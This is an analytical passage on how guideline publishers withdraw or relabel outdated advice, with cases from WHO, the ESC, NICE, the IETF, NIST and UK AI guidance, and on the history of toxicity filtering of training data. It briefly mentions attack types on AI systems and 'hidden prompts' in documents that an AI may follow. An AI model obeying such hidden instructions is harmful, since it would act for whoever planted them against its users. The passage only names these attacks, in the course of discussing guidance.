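| January 2022 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts casirivimab-imdevimab because of omicron |
| 3 March 2022 | WHO changes its advice on casirivimab-imdevimab because of omicron |
| April 2022 | The FDA takes sotrovimab off the US market |
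| 22 April and 14 July 2022 | WHO publishes two more versions of the guideline and keeps its recommendation of sotrovimab |
| 16 September 2022 | WHO strongly recommends against both treatments |

A conditional recommendation leaves room for doctors and patients to choose differently. According to the BMJ, the September advice was strong because the panel judged that almost all well-informed patients would refuse the drugs.

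WHO based the reversal on laboratory tests, without waiting for new trials in patients. In a neutralisation test, researchers mix the virus with different amounts of antibody, add the mixture to cells and measure how much antibody it takes to prevent half of the infection. *Evaluating in vivo effectiveness of sotrovimab for the treatment of Omicron subvariant* cites a test in which it took about 50 times as much sotrovimab to neutralise BA.2, a form of omicron, as to neutralise the original virus.

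The panel agreed that an antibody with no neutralising effect in the laboratory very probably does not help patients, so a failed laboratory test could justify withdrawing a recommendation. But it wanted clinical trials before recommending any new antibody, even one that neutralised the current variants. This makes sense because the drugs work by neutralising the virus. An antibody that can't do that in a dish is unlikely to do it in a patient, but it may fail in patients for other reasons even if it passes the laboratory test. AI safety advice could follow the same rule. A quick test showing that a safeguard fails on a new model may be enough to withdraw advice to rely on it, even if a pass would not be enough to recommend it.

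Penny Ward, a professor of pharmaceutical medicine at King's College London, told the Inquirer that WHO's decision came a little late, since American officials had begun to question sotrovimab in February. The timeline supports this criticism, because WHO published two versions of the guideline after the FDA had acted, and the format allowed a change to a single recommendation in either. WHO had also faced complaints about being slow to recommend drugs. In January 2022 the Science Media Centre (2022), which collects expert comments for journalists, quoted a call for WHO to keep pace with regulators, who were approving treatments months before its guideline covered them.

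Other critics thought that WHO had gone too far. European regulators still recommended both treatments in September 2022. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Mary Wu and colleagues proposed changing the advice on antibodies, and members of the WHO panel replied in *WHO Living Guidelines on antivirals for COVID-19 are evidence-based* (2022). The panel members accepted Wu's laboratory results as further evidence that sotrovimab neutralised BA.2 and two later forms of omicron equally well. This similarity matters because there was some evidence from patients with BA.2. *Real-world effectiveness of sotrovimab for the treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a review of studies from when BA.2 was dominant, suggests that the drug still prevented severe illness despite its weaker performance in the laboratory. The reviewers urge caution because the studies differed in their patients, methods and outcomes.

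The case against sotrovimab was therefore less clear than the panel's rule implies. The rule concerned antibodies with no neutralising effect, whereas sotrovimab's effect was much weaker but may not have disappeared. A conditional recommendation against it might have fitted the evidence better. The dispute arose because the virus had changed. Nobody had shown that the original trials were faulty, so doctors who gave the drugs in 2021 had no reason to regret it.

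WHO keeps its old advice available and labels it as outdated. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025), the web page for the current version, lists 14 "previous (now outdated)" versions with dates and links, so readers can find what WHO advised on any day since September 2020. But the label is on the web page, and copies of the files circulate elsewhere. A copy of the September 2022 guideline on a health library's website has no such warning on its opening pages, though it does state that it will expire two years after publication unless WHO updates it first. A reader in 2023 could not have told from that copy that WHO had already replaced it, but a reader after September 2024 can see that it is no longer current.

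### Deleting advice or advising against it

WHO recommended against the two antibody treatments instead of just deleting its earlier recommendations for them. Deletion would have left readers unsure why the recommendations were gone, but recommending against the drugs required the panel to defend a stronger claim.

Augustsson, Casales Morici and colleagues (2022), in *National governance of de-implementation of low-value care*, interviewed 12 senior officials at Swedish national health bodies about how they get doctors to abandon practices that do little good. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) removes outdated recommendations from its guidelines and also publishes "do not do" recommendations for practices that should stop. One official described a "do not do" recommendation as a signal that "this is so bad that you should simply stop doing it".

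The officials found it much harder to advise against a practice than to recommend a new one. They could often show that a treatment lacked good evidence, but seldom that it didn't work, because few researchers had studied the question well enough. Doctors also defended treatments they had used for years. One agency drew so much criticism for advising against keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis that it then required unambiguous proof before naming another practice, and no other practice met that standard. None of the organisations believed it had a formal mandate to lead this work. Some officials expected better treatments to replace the old ones without further help, but Augustsson and colleagues found little evidence that this happens.

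Deleting a recommendation is easier than issuing a "do not do" recommendation because a publisher can remove advice when support for it has weakened, without having to prove that the practice fails. There are also options between the two. WHO's September 2022 guideline recommends against ivermectin "except in the context of a clinical trial", which discourages routine prescribing but still allows research. A publisher can also withdraw a recommendation and explain that the evidence no longer supports advice either way. That would give readers more information than a deletion and require less proof than "do not do".

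Clear advice against a practice may not end it. Sweden's national guidelines contained 83 "do not do" recommendations by November 2024 (Socialstyrelsen, 2024). Augustsson and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish investigation of six practices in which only one became less common after receiving the label. Six cases without a comparison group can't show what the label achieved, because use of the other five might have risen without it. No one compared the label with deleting the recommendation either.

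A larger evaluation, Socialstyrelsen's *Vård som inte bör göras* ("care that should not be given", 2023), helps explain why discouraged practices persist. The agency surveyed regional health authorities and clinics about practices in 11 areas of medicine and dentistry and found several still in use. Clinics often replied that the benefits outweighed the risks for a particular patient, though it was unclear what they counted as a benefit. Doctors were also reluctant to end treatments that patients had been taking for years, and some prescribed what patients asked for. In other cases the advice had not reached the clinic, or staff were unsure which practices it covered.

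Compliance was high for some recommendations. Under the guidelines, clinics should not diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from computerised attention tests alone, and 91% of the 149 clinics that answered reported never doing so. But several said they had never worked that way, so the figure is little evidence that the recommendation changed behaviour. Socialstyrelsen also had trouble measuring the unwanted practices, because most medical registers track the care that patients should receive.

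Most regions had not planned or made any effort to phase out the practices, some because they believed they already complied. Socialstyrelsen concluded that some practices would persist despite information and training unless regions also changed how they paid for care. In June 2024 the Swedish government asked the agency to help regions with this work. Socialstyrelsen's final report (2025) identifies ten areas that need development, including working conditions in clinics and better follow-up of whether the practices decline.

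## What happens when discredited advice stays in force?

Medical bodies can retire a single recommendation, but they don't always do so quickly, even when the research behind it can no longer be trusted. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) kept a heart treatment at its strongest level of recommendation for more than two and a half years after misconduct had discredited the main trials supporting it. NICE had a similar problem with a device used in caesarean births, and withdrew its guidance seven months before a replacement was ready.

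### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. Surgery stresses the heart, so doctors hoped that a short course of the drugs around the time of an operation would prevent heart attacks. The strongest support came from DECREASE, a group of trials led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of hospital performance measures, reports that the first trial, published in 1999, stopped early because the drug seemed to save so many lives. American health bodies then made the practice a measure of hospital quality.

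That trial had only 112 patients. POISE, a much larger trial published in 2008, compared the beta-blocker metoprolol with a placebo in 8,351 patients. Those on metoprolol had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (3.6% against 5.1%), but more of them died (3.1% against 2.3%) and twice as many had strokes.

The ESC considered both trials in its guideline, *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (Poldermans, Bax and colleagues, 2009). The panel, which Poldermans chaired, suggested that high doses explained some of the harm in POISE, where treatment began hours before surgery and some patients received 400 mg in the first day. It advised doctors to start with a low dose at least a week before the operation and adjust it to the patient's heart rate. This was a class I recommendation, the strongest kind, for patients with coronary disease and for anyone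 having high-risk surgery.

Cole and Francis (2014), in *Perioperative β blockade*, criticised the ESC over the events described below. The dates come from their article, the ESC's statements and two news reports, NEJM Journal Watch's *European Heart Guidelines Based on Disgraced Research* (2013) and Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). The date of the interim advice comes from an ESC press release carried by Medical Xpress (2014).

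| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The ESC issues the class I recommendation |
| Late 2011 | Misconduct discredits the DECREASE trials, and the ESC leaves the recommendation unchanged |
| 31 July 2013 | A meta-analysis of the remaining trials finds 27% higher mortality with beta-blockers |
| August 2013 | The ESC issues interim advice |
| January 2014 | The ESC's journal publishes an article estimating the number of deaths, then removes it |
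| 7 February 2014 | The ESC answers its critics and promises a new guideline by summer |
| 31 July 2014 | The class I recommendation ends as a new guideline replaces the old one |

Even then the ESC did not advise against starting beta-blockers in coronary patients. *Comments on 2014 ESC/ESA Guidelines* gives the new level for this treatment as IIb, which on the ESC's scale means doctors may consider it.

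### Harmful or merely unproven?

Darrel Francis's group at Imperial College London published a meta-analysis in July 2013. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it pooled the results of nine trials with 10,529 patients. In the beta-blocker groups, 162 of 5,264 patients died, compared with 129 of 5,265 on placebo. The risk of death was 27% higher with beta-blockers (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%).

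A year later, Cole and Francis described the same analysis as covering the "remaining 11 credible" trials. This looks like a slip, because the 27% result comes from nine trials, and the total reaches eleven only if one adds the two DECREASE trials that the group had analysed separately.

The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) replied in *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014), which summarised an editorial in the society's journal. The editors argued that POISE dominated the result and had used high doses that the ESC did not recommend. They added that journals had retracted only one of Poldermans's papers, so the validity of the 1999 trial remained uncertain. They cited a study of patient records that supported using beta blockers, at least outside vascular surgery, and called for a proper trial.

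The ESC was right about POISE, which accounted for 129 of the 162 deaths on beta-blockers and 97 of the 129 on placebo. Without POISE, 33 of 1,090 patients on beta-blockers died and 32 of 1,088 on placebo, or about 3% in each group. But the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* reports that a review for the American guideline linked the drugs to strokes and slow heart rates whether or not it included POISE.

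But equal death rates are no reason to recommend a drug, and the ESC had little other evidence for the gentler regimen it preferred. Francis told NEJM Journal Watch that no trial outside the DECREASE family had tested introducing the drugs gradually. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a systematic review, likewise concluded that without DECREASE there were too few data on starting the drugs two or more days before surgery. The ESC itself wrote that a trial was needed to learn whether its regimen "might be beneficial or harmful". That is hard to reconcile with a class I recommendation, which should require evidence or general agreement that a treatment is beneficial.

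Sanjay Kaul, one of the experts NEJM Journal Watch interviewed, agreed that the evidence did not support strong recommendations for the drugs, but said that "the mortality evidence against beta-blockade is not robust." This seems the best reading of what people knew in 2013. The evidence was too weak to prove that the guideline had killed patients, but the ESC needed much less evidence to withdraw its strongest endorsement.

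Later research has not fully settled the matter. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of meta-analyses, estimates that the drugs prevent one heart attack for every 72 surgical patients treated and cause one death for every 214. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* found lower mortality among beta-blocker users after hip fracture surgery, though users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The same study notes that an American health agency promoted the practice in 2001 but amended its advice in 2013, saying the practice was not safe for all surgical patients.

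### A warning at the front of the PDF

The ESC added a page to the front of the 2009 guideline's PDF with a joint statement from itself and two American heart organisations. In it, the three organisations say that they are updating their guidelines and that, in the meantime, starting beta-blockers "should not be considered routine" and doctors should decide case by case. The page also directs readers to an expression of concern published in the ESC's journal in 2013.

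A doctor who opened the PDF would therefore see the warning before the old advice, which is better than finding it on a separate news page. But the warning does not mention DECREASE or identify the recommendations it affects. The class I recommendations remain unaltered in the original table about fifteen pages later. Someone who turned straight to the table, or had saved the file before the ESC added the warning, would have missed it.

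The warning is also out of date. It is undated and carries only the 2009 reference of the guideline it precedes. A copy downloaded from the journal's website in November 2022 still describes the new guidelines as under way, eight years after the ESC published its own. The ESC updated the file once to add the warning but apparently never updated it again to name the replacement.

### Estimating the deaths

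Francis's group calculated that the recommendation might be causing as many as 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. In January 2014 Cole and Francis published an article in the ESC's *European Heart Journal* that put the possible toll across Europe at 800,000 over five years. They later set out the arithmetic in a comment on Retraction Watch's report:

40 million operations a year × 1.9% mortality × (0.27 ÷ 1.27) ≈ 160,000 deaths a year

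If the 27% figure is right, the last term is the share of deaths among treated patients that the drug caused. The calculation assumes that all 40 million patients started beta-blockers and faced the same added risk as patients in the trials. Another reader objected that many operations are minor and many patients are at low risk. The 2009 guideline put the number of major operations on European patients with cardiac risk at roughly 7 million a year. With that number, the estimate is about 28,000 deaths a year, ranging from about 1,300 to 50,000 across the confidence interval. These figures still assume that every such patient started the drug because of the guideline, and nobody knows how many did. Francis told NEJM Journal Watch that there was no reliable way to assess the true damage.

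The article's history is another reason for caution. The journal removed it after 48 hours, leaving the headline online with no explanation. The editor, Thomas Lüscher, told a journalist that a colleague had mistakenly let it bypass peer review. When the February editorial rebutted the article, readers could no longer see it, as BioSpace complained in *A "Disappeared" Article, Finally Published, Raises More Disturbing Questions Of Scientific Misconduct*. A revised version appeared eight months after the original. The 800,000 figure is a rough calculation that had not passed peer review when it made headlines, and people should not cite it as a count of deaths, although the removal does not show that it was wrong.

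### NICE withdraws guidance without a replacement

NICE's case concerned a silicone balloon that doctors place in the vagina and inflate before an emergency caesarean, to lift a baby's head that is stuck deep in the pelvis. NICE had published guidance on the device twice. In June 2023 it withdrew the newer version, explaining on that version's page that a journal had retracted a 2016 paper its committee had used (NICE, 2023). On the older version's page, NICE told readers to rely on that version in the meantime.

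The 2016 trial's research team had also written an earlier study of the device, Seal, Dey and colleagues (2014), *Does elevating the fetal head prior to delivery using a fetal pillow*. A second journal retracted that study after the researchers failed to answer questions about their data. The *Statement of Retraction* (2024) appeared on 14 May. Four months later NICE withdrew the older guidance too, because a journal had retracted the main evidence behind it. NICE did not name the paper, but it was probably the 2014 study.

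NICE had no replacement ready when it withdrew its guidance. Its notice, relayed on 17 September in BMFMS's *NICE – Guidance withdrawn* (2024), explained the withdrawal, said a replacement was due in April 2025 and directed doctors to a general procedure for introducing new techniques safely. The replacement, NICE's *Balloon disimpaction of the baby's head at emergency caesarean* (2025), came out on 23 April as planned. It restricts the device to formal research but allows hospitals already using it to continue, and encourages them to collect data. NICE added this exception after clinicians objected to the draft, according to its *Consultation comments and responses* (2025). NICE reported no major safety concerns, so the exception is easier to defend than it would be for a treatment suspected of causing deaths.

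The new page lists the documents it replaces and, according to NICE (2025), is due for review by the end of 2028. Readers could still confuse the withdrawn 2023 guidance, IPG744, with the current guidance, which NICE has since renumbered HTG744.

NICE could have acted sooner on the older guidance. NICE's *Interventional procedure overview of balloon disimpaction of the baby's head* describes a 2024 systematic review that left out the retracted trial and judged a second study, with similar authors, data and methods, to be at risk of retraction. When the reviewers reran their analysis without the second study, the balloon's apparent reduction in the risk of the surgical cut tearing further fell from 21% to 10%. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The reviewers did this before the journal retracted the study, and NICE could have run a similar check in June 2023 before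 sending readers back to the older guidance.

Withdrawing national guidance does not remove the copies and local rules based on it. In *Use of fetal pillow for failed trial of instrumental delivery* (2021), Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust told staff to use the balloon whenever they expected a difficult delivery of the head at this stage of labour, and to follow the protocol until a revised one was in place. The manufacturer, CooperSurgical, still lists the 2016 trial as a reference in its *Fetal Pillow Instructions for Use* (2026). Retracted trials can also persist in systematic reviews, which Xu, Fan and colleagues study in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025).

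### What held up the correction

Both organisations gave a lot of weight to formal retraction. NICE acted only after journals had retracted the papers, and the ESC cited the lack of retractions as a reason to doubt its critics' case. But a journal has to decide whether a paper is unsound, which can take years or never happen. The university that investigated DECREASE looked back only ten years, so it never examined the 1999 trial. A guideline panel has the easier task of deciding whether it would still make the recommendation without the suspect studies. By the end of 2011, a panel that did this would probably no longer have recommended beta-blockers. Waiting for retractions, as NICE did, would not have helped, since most of the suspect papers had still not been retracted in 2014. It would work even less well for AI safety advice, much of which rests on company blog posts and preprints that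 no journal can retract.

The ESC also waited to revise the whole guideline. In July 2013 the chair of its guidelines committee expected a new version in the first months of 2014 and promised an urgent task force. By February 2014 the expected date had moved to summer. The guideline covered statins, stress tests and much else, but the ESC could have changed the few lines on beta-blockers without finishing that other work. It had agreed on interim wording with two other organisations within weeks of the meta-analysis.

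NICE's quicker withdrawal left doctors without specific national guidance for seven months. That was reasonable for a device with little good evidence behind it, but withdrawing a whole document can do harm when some of its advice is sound. The 2009 heart guideline also recommended that doctors keep giving beta-blockers to patients who already took them for heart disease, because observational studies had linked stopping the drugs before surgery to more deaths. The ESC needed to withdraw its advice on starting the drugs while making clear that its advice on continuing them still applied.

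Blame probably made the advice harder to withdraw. Poldermans had led the trials and chaired the panel that relied on them, and Steen Dalby Kristensen, one of the revision's two leaders, had also sat on that panel. Withdrawing the advice could have looked like admitting that the ESC's process had failed, and the estimates of deaths made such an admission more damaging. There is no direct evidence that this slowed the ESC down. But much of the public argument was about whether the guideline had killed people, which nobody could settle with the available data. The ESC could have lowered the recommendation in 2011 without taking a position on that question, by stating that the main supporting trials were no longer reliable.

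Francis's group urged guideline bodies not to let disputes over blame delay a retraction. It also proposed that future guidelines name people who commit in advance to retracting the advice immediately if it proves harmful. That would make clear who has to act, but requiring proof of harm is too strict a test. Under it, the ESC could have kept its class I recommendation for as long as the argument about POISE continued.

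## How do standards bodies and governments mark replaced documents?

Outside medicine, standards bodies and governments routinely replace documents and use standard labels to alert people who find the old text. Most of these labels apply to a whole document, and some appear only on the web page that lists it, so someone with a saved copy won't see them. Publishers of AI guidance use these labels inconsistently.

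### "Obsolete" and "Historic" internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs. It does not edit an RFC after publication, so it has to issue a new RFC to change a standard. *RFC Style Guide* (Ginoza, Mahoney and Russo, 2025) describes two fields for the new document's first page. "Obsoletes" lists the RFCs the new RFC replaces, and "Updates" lists those it changes or adds to.

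The old RFC can't have a matching field because its text is fixed, so the IETF puts the "Obsoleted by" label in its online index instead. Brian Carpenter's *Moving RFCs 793, 1065, 1723 and 1725 to Historic*, a message to an IETF mailing list in December 2024, points out that although people who check the index learn about the replacement at once, anyone who reads only the RFC "will be none the wiser".

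The IETF also has a separate label, "Historic", for technology that it no longer recommends. The IESG (2014), the steering group that approves IETF standards, explained how "Historic" differs from "obsolete" using SMTP, the system that carries email between servers. The RFC that first described SMTP is obsolete because newer RFCs describe it better, but SMTP itself is still current. If the IETF marked SMTP as Historic, it would be advising people to stop using it.

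AI guidance needs the same distinction, because a new edition of a testing guide might explain a sound test more clearly or drop a test that nobody should use any more.

Adding an "Obsoletes" line is easy, but making an RFC Historic requires a public call for comments and a formal decision. Until around 2014, readers had trouble finding out why the IETF had made an RFC Historic, because nothing linked the RFC to the explanation. The IESG fixed this with "status-change documents", which record the reason and are linked to the RFC in the IETF's online database. The IESG still retires standards this way. In January 2026, its notice *The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Ghostbusters Record to Historic* (2026) announced the retirement of a format for the contact details of people who manage internet routing certificates.

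The labels are less useful when the IETF applies them unevenly. Carpenter counted 663 obsolete standards documents that the IETF had not marked Historic, and objected to a proposal to mark just four. One of the four was an old specification of TCP, which is still among the internet's basic protocols, so the label would have blurred the distinction the IESG drew in 2014. Readers might also have wondered why only those four were marked.

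Draft notes by the IESG also describe "considerable confusion" about what the "Updates" label means, because authors have used it for critical fixes, optional extensions and background information. Someone who sees the label can't tell whether following the old text alone is dangerous.

### A warning inside the file

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can put a warning in the document itself. NIST's *Publication Decision Options* sets out what the agency can do after reviewing one of its cryptography publications:

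| Decision | What NIST does |
|---|---|
| Reaffirm | Leaves the text alone and adds "Publication is current as of" and a date to the title page |
| Update | Corrects errors or clarifies wording, and lists the changes in the document |
| Revise | Makes significant changes after public comment and issues a new revision |
| Convert | Withdraws the publication but moves some of its content elsewhere |
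| Withdraw | Announces its intention, considers public comments and then withdraws the publication |

NIST can skip the comment period when, for example, it finds technical errors that could harm people who rely on the document. Whenever it changes or withdraws a publication, it keeps the original at the same permanent link and adds a cover page showing the publication's status, so old citations still work and people who follow them see the warning before the advice.

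A reaffirmation tells readers when someone last checked the advice, which they could not learn from most living medical reviews.

NIST also withdraws documents it does not intend to replace. NIST (2018) announced in July that it would withdraw eleven computer security publications on 1 August because they were out of date. It kept them online for historical reference.

On the cover page of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), a draft standard on passwords and other ways of logging in, NIST warns that it has withdrawn the draft and provides it "solely for historical purposes". The page gives the withdrawal date, 1 August 2025, and the title and link of the final version, but does not explain what changed.

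### NIST turns against routine password changes

For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. NIST's 2017 guidelines advised against this. NIST explained in an FAQ that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, and when they do change it, they often alter the old one in a predictable way, such as increasing a number. A thief who knows the old password may then be able to guess the new one. NIST still required a change when there was evidence of a compromise.

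This reasoning is about how people behave and does not depend on any new technology. People probably chose passwords the same way when experts still recommended regular changes, so the older advice was probably always weaker than it seemed.

NIST's 2017 guidelines said that organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes, which discouraged the practice without banning it. The next major revision, finalised on 31 July 2025, changed this to "SHALL NOT", so an organisation that forces routine changes no longer complies with the standard. According to NIST, the revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments.

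The web page for *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) names the version it supersedes and lists the dates of both public drafts. That is enough for someone who wants the current document. But the label covers the whole standard and doesn't show that the rule on password changes became stricter. The rule also moved from section 5.1.1.2 to section 3.1.1.2, so a company policy that cited the old section number would send people to the wrong place.

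Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended expiring passwords, "as in the 2000s". He asked it to add a plainer sentence to the draft: "Passwords SHALL NOT expire." This is one person's experience and can't show how common the mistake was, but it suggests that some specialists were still following the old advice seven years after NIST reversed it in 2017.

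A better label on the old document might not have helped much. People who learned a rule years ago have little reason to look it up again, and many others know it only from their employer's policy. A publisher that reverses widely used advice probably needs to tell those who apply or enforce it, such as the makers of login software and auditors.

### Two editions of NIST's guide to attacks on AI

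NIST has been less clear about one of its AI publications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) classifies the ways attackers can make AI systems malfunction or reveal private data, and describes possible defences. NIST calls this the 2023 edition, although it came out in January 2024. In March 2025, NIST published a second edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

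Developers who rely on the old edition would miss the new one's sections on the security of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and on benchmarks for measuring vulnerability to attack. NIST also reported that it had reorganised the material on generative AI to reflect recent developments and added an index of attacks. In 2024 NIST listed the four main types of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, but its release page for the new edition has "misuse" in place of "abuse". One purpose of the guide is to give the field a common language, so it is a problem if some people keep using the old edition without knowing about the new one.

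Readers could easily find the old edition of the NIST document without learning that it had been replaced. In July 2025, four months after the new edition came out, a copy of the old PDF had no withdrawal cover, and the press release for the old edition still described it as "new guidance". In December 2025, NIST's catalogue page for the old edition did not mention the new one. A notice elsewhere on NIST's website would not have helped someone who arrived at any of these.

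The link from the new edition back to the old one is also weak. NIST's page for the password standard has a "Supersedes" line directly below the publication date, but its page for Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition has no such line there. That page does record small corrections, noting an error on one of the opening pages and a corrected PDF with updated author affiliations.

NIST added to the confusion by announcing that it had now "finalized" the January 2024 guidelines. This makes the first edition sound like a draft, but NIST's editorial board had approved it for publication. NIST may think of the editions as annual snapshots, since each has a year in its number and the agency plans to update the guide every year. That would be reasonable, and it might explain why the old edition has no withdrawal cover. But the year doesn't tell readers whether a newer edition exists. A line on the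 old edition's page naming the latest one would be enough to tell them.

### The UK replaces its framework for generative AI

The British government did better with its *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, which advised civil servants on using generative AI safely. It published the framework in January 2024 and replaced it with the AI Playbook about 13 months later. The framework's GOV.UK page now has a notice that the government has withdrawn the document and that the Playbook supersedes it. The old PDF is still available below the notice, so people can check the old advice.

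The UK government also explained what had changed. Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) described the Playbook as an expansion of the old guidance to cover other kinds of AI, such as computer vision and speech recognition. The Playbook itself lists the changes since the framework, such as moving the guidance on building AI systems into separate articles and online courses. Without that list, someone comparing the two documents might have concluded that the government no longer endorsed the missing material.

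But the UK government seems to have overlooked an earlier page, its *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023), which sets out general principles. In June 2026, three years after publication, the page had no withdrawal notice, and its most recent update, from January 2024, had added a link to the framework. A civil servant who started there would have to follow that link to a withdrawn document to find out about the Playbook. The government may have meant to keep the 2023 principles in force, but nothing on the page indicates whether it did.

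GOV.UK publishes a short history of changes to each page. The history for the 2023 guidance has three entries: its first publication, the addition of a government department to the page's details, and the link to the framework. None of them records a change to the advice, so the 2024 "last updated" date isn't evidence that anyone had reviewed it.

### AI guidance that calls itself living

Readers of a living document have no old edition to confuse with the new one, but they need another way to find out what has changed and when.

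Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, issued *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023 and describes it as a living document that can respond to new capabilities. Developers select the type of model they have built and how they plan to release it, and the website shows a list of recommended practices. Neither the introduction nor the selection form has a version date or a list of changes.

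Parts of the form look old. Its examples of chatbots include Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, and it gives GPT-4 as its example of a model that handles several kinds of input. Partnership on AI may have revised other parts of the guidance since then, but a developer would struggle to tell which parts are current.

The outdated examples could also lead a developer to the wrong advice. The form lists Claude and ChatGPT under "Advanced Narrow and General Purpose", the middle of three categories. But a model belongs in the highest category, "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier", if its provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, and both products can now do this. A developer who goes by the examples would choose the middle category and receive recommendations meant for less capable systems, even though the criteria point to the highest category and the form advises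 picking the higher one when in doubt. Partnership on AI could fix much of the problem by changing a few lines, since the criteria have lasted better than the product names.

The European Commission published an update to its living guidelines on generative AI in research on 8 May 2026, according to *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) on era.gv.at, an Austrian site on European research policy. The update included new recommendations about other people using AI during meetings and a warning to organisations about "hidden prompts", instructions that a person reading a document cannot see but an AI system may follow.

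The Austrian site calls this revision "limited and technical", which could lead busy people to skip it. But a university that had already adopted the guidelines would need to act on the new recommendations, for example by checking how it uses AI to process documents from outside. Whether a revision is minor depends on what readers have to do differently, so a short list of added, changed and removed recommendations would be more useful than an overall description.

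Other organisations also have to tell their readers about updates. In *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, NKS MSC, a German advice service for research funding, says only that the Commission has "recently updated" the guidelines, which are for researchers, research institutions and funders. A researcher who reads this a year later won't know whether it refers to the May 2026 version or a later one.

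### When a government revokes the order behind the advice

Governments can also abandon the policy that led to a piece of guidance without judging the guidance itself. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to work on making AI safe and trustworthy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

By then NIST had written a good deal of technical guidance in response. In spring 2024 NIST (2024) released four drafts for public comment as part of its work under the order. A page that NIST (2025) kept about this work, which survives in a copy from January 2025, also lists:

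- a final report on reducing the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, from November 2024;
- a first draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models;
- a draft on evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published data can reveal about any one person.

As with other political reversals, revoking the order did not show that the advice was wrong. The technical case for labelling synthetic images in a particular way, for example, does not depend on who is president.

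It is harder to tell which of these documents NIST still endorses. The final report has its own permanent link, and the revocation did not automatically withdraw it. The drafts were less secure because NIST had never adopted them as final advice and could stop working on them. If it did, the abandoned drafts would look the same as drafts it was still revising.

NIST continued its technical work on AI security after the revocation, publishing the second edition of its guide to attacks two months later with an author from the US AI Safety Institute. But some older policy advice became harder to find where it was first published. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists copies, stored outside NIST's website, of reports by the national AI advisory committee, including its May 2024 recommendations on AI safety. The list shows the committee's work as of 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation. The timing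 suggests a link with the change of government but doesn't prove one, and saving copies of reports is different from withdrawing them.

None of the standard labels quite fits guidance in this position. Marking it "withdrawn" would suggest that NIST had rejected the advice, and leaving it unmarked would suggest that the policy behind it was still in force. NIST could avoid both mistakes with a dated note stating that the order is no longer in force and whether the agency still recommends the technical measures.

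## What happened to the advice to filter toxic text from training data?

Developers first train language models on huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining. Early safety advice was to remove toxic text (insults, hatred and obscenity) from these collections. Since 2021, researchers have found that the usual filters also remove a lot of harmless text, and that a model trained without toxic language can be worse at recognising it. But newer research supports filtering to keep models from learning dangerous technical knowledge.

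### Word lists and toxicity scores

The simplest filter is a blocklist of banned words. When Google researchers built C4, a widely used dataset of English web pages, they dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Other developers block whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in a page's address.

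Developers can also use software to score how toxic each text is and drop anything above a threshold. The standard tool was the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data.

The advice seemed sound because a model learns to imitate its training text, so removing insults should leave it fewer to imitate. Word lists also take little compute to run on hundreds of millions of pages. Researchers tried the same idea on models that had already been trained, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes training OpenAI's GPT-2 further on only non-toxic text. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey, listed filtering among the most common ways to make pretraining safer but also called strict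 filtering a "double-edged sword".

### What the blocklist removed from C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but those documents held 21% of the text. On average, they were about three times as long as the documents that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

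Much of the removed text was harmless. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. In a small sample of removed documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist removed much of what it was meant to remove, but it also removed pages about same-sex marriage.

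The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough, because they came from a model trained on tweets and census data, but the gap is large. The blocklist was not the main reason that African American English is so rare in C4, because the figures imply that the dialect made up only about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after.

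Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. They argued that models trained on the filtered text would work badly for people whose writing the blocklists had removed, though they did not train models to test this.

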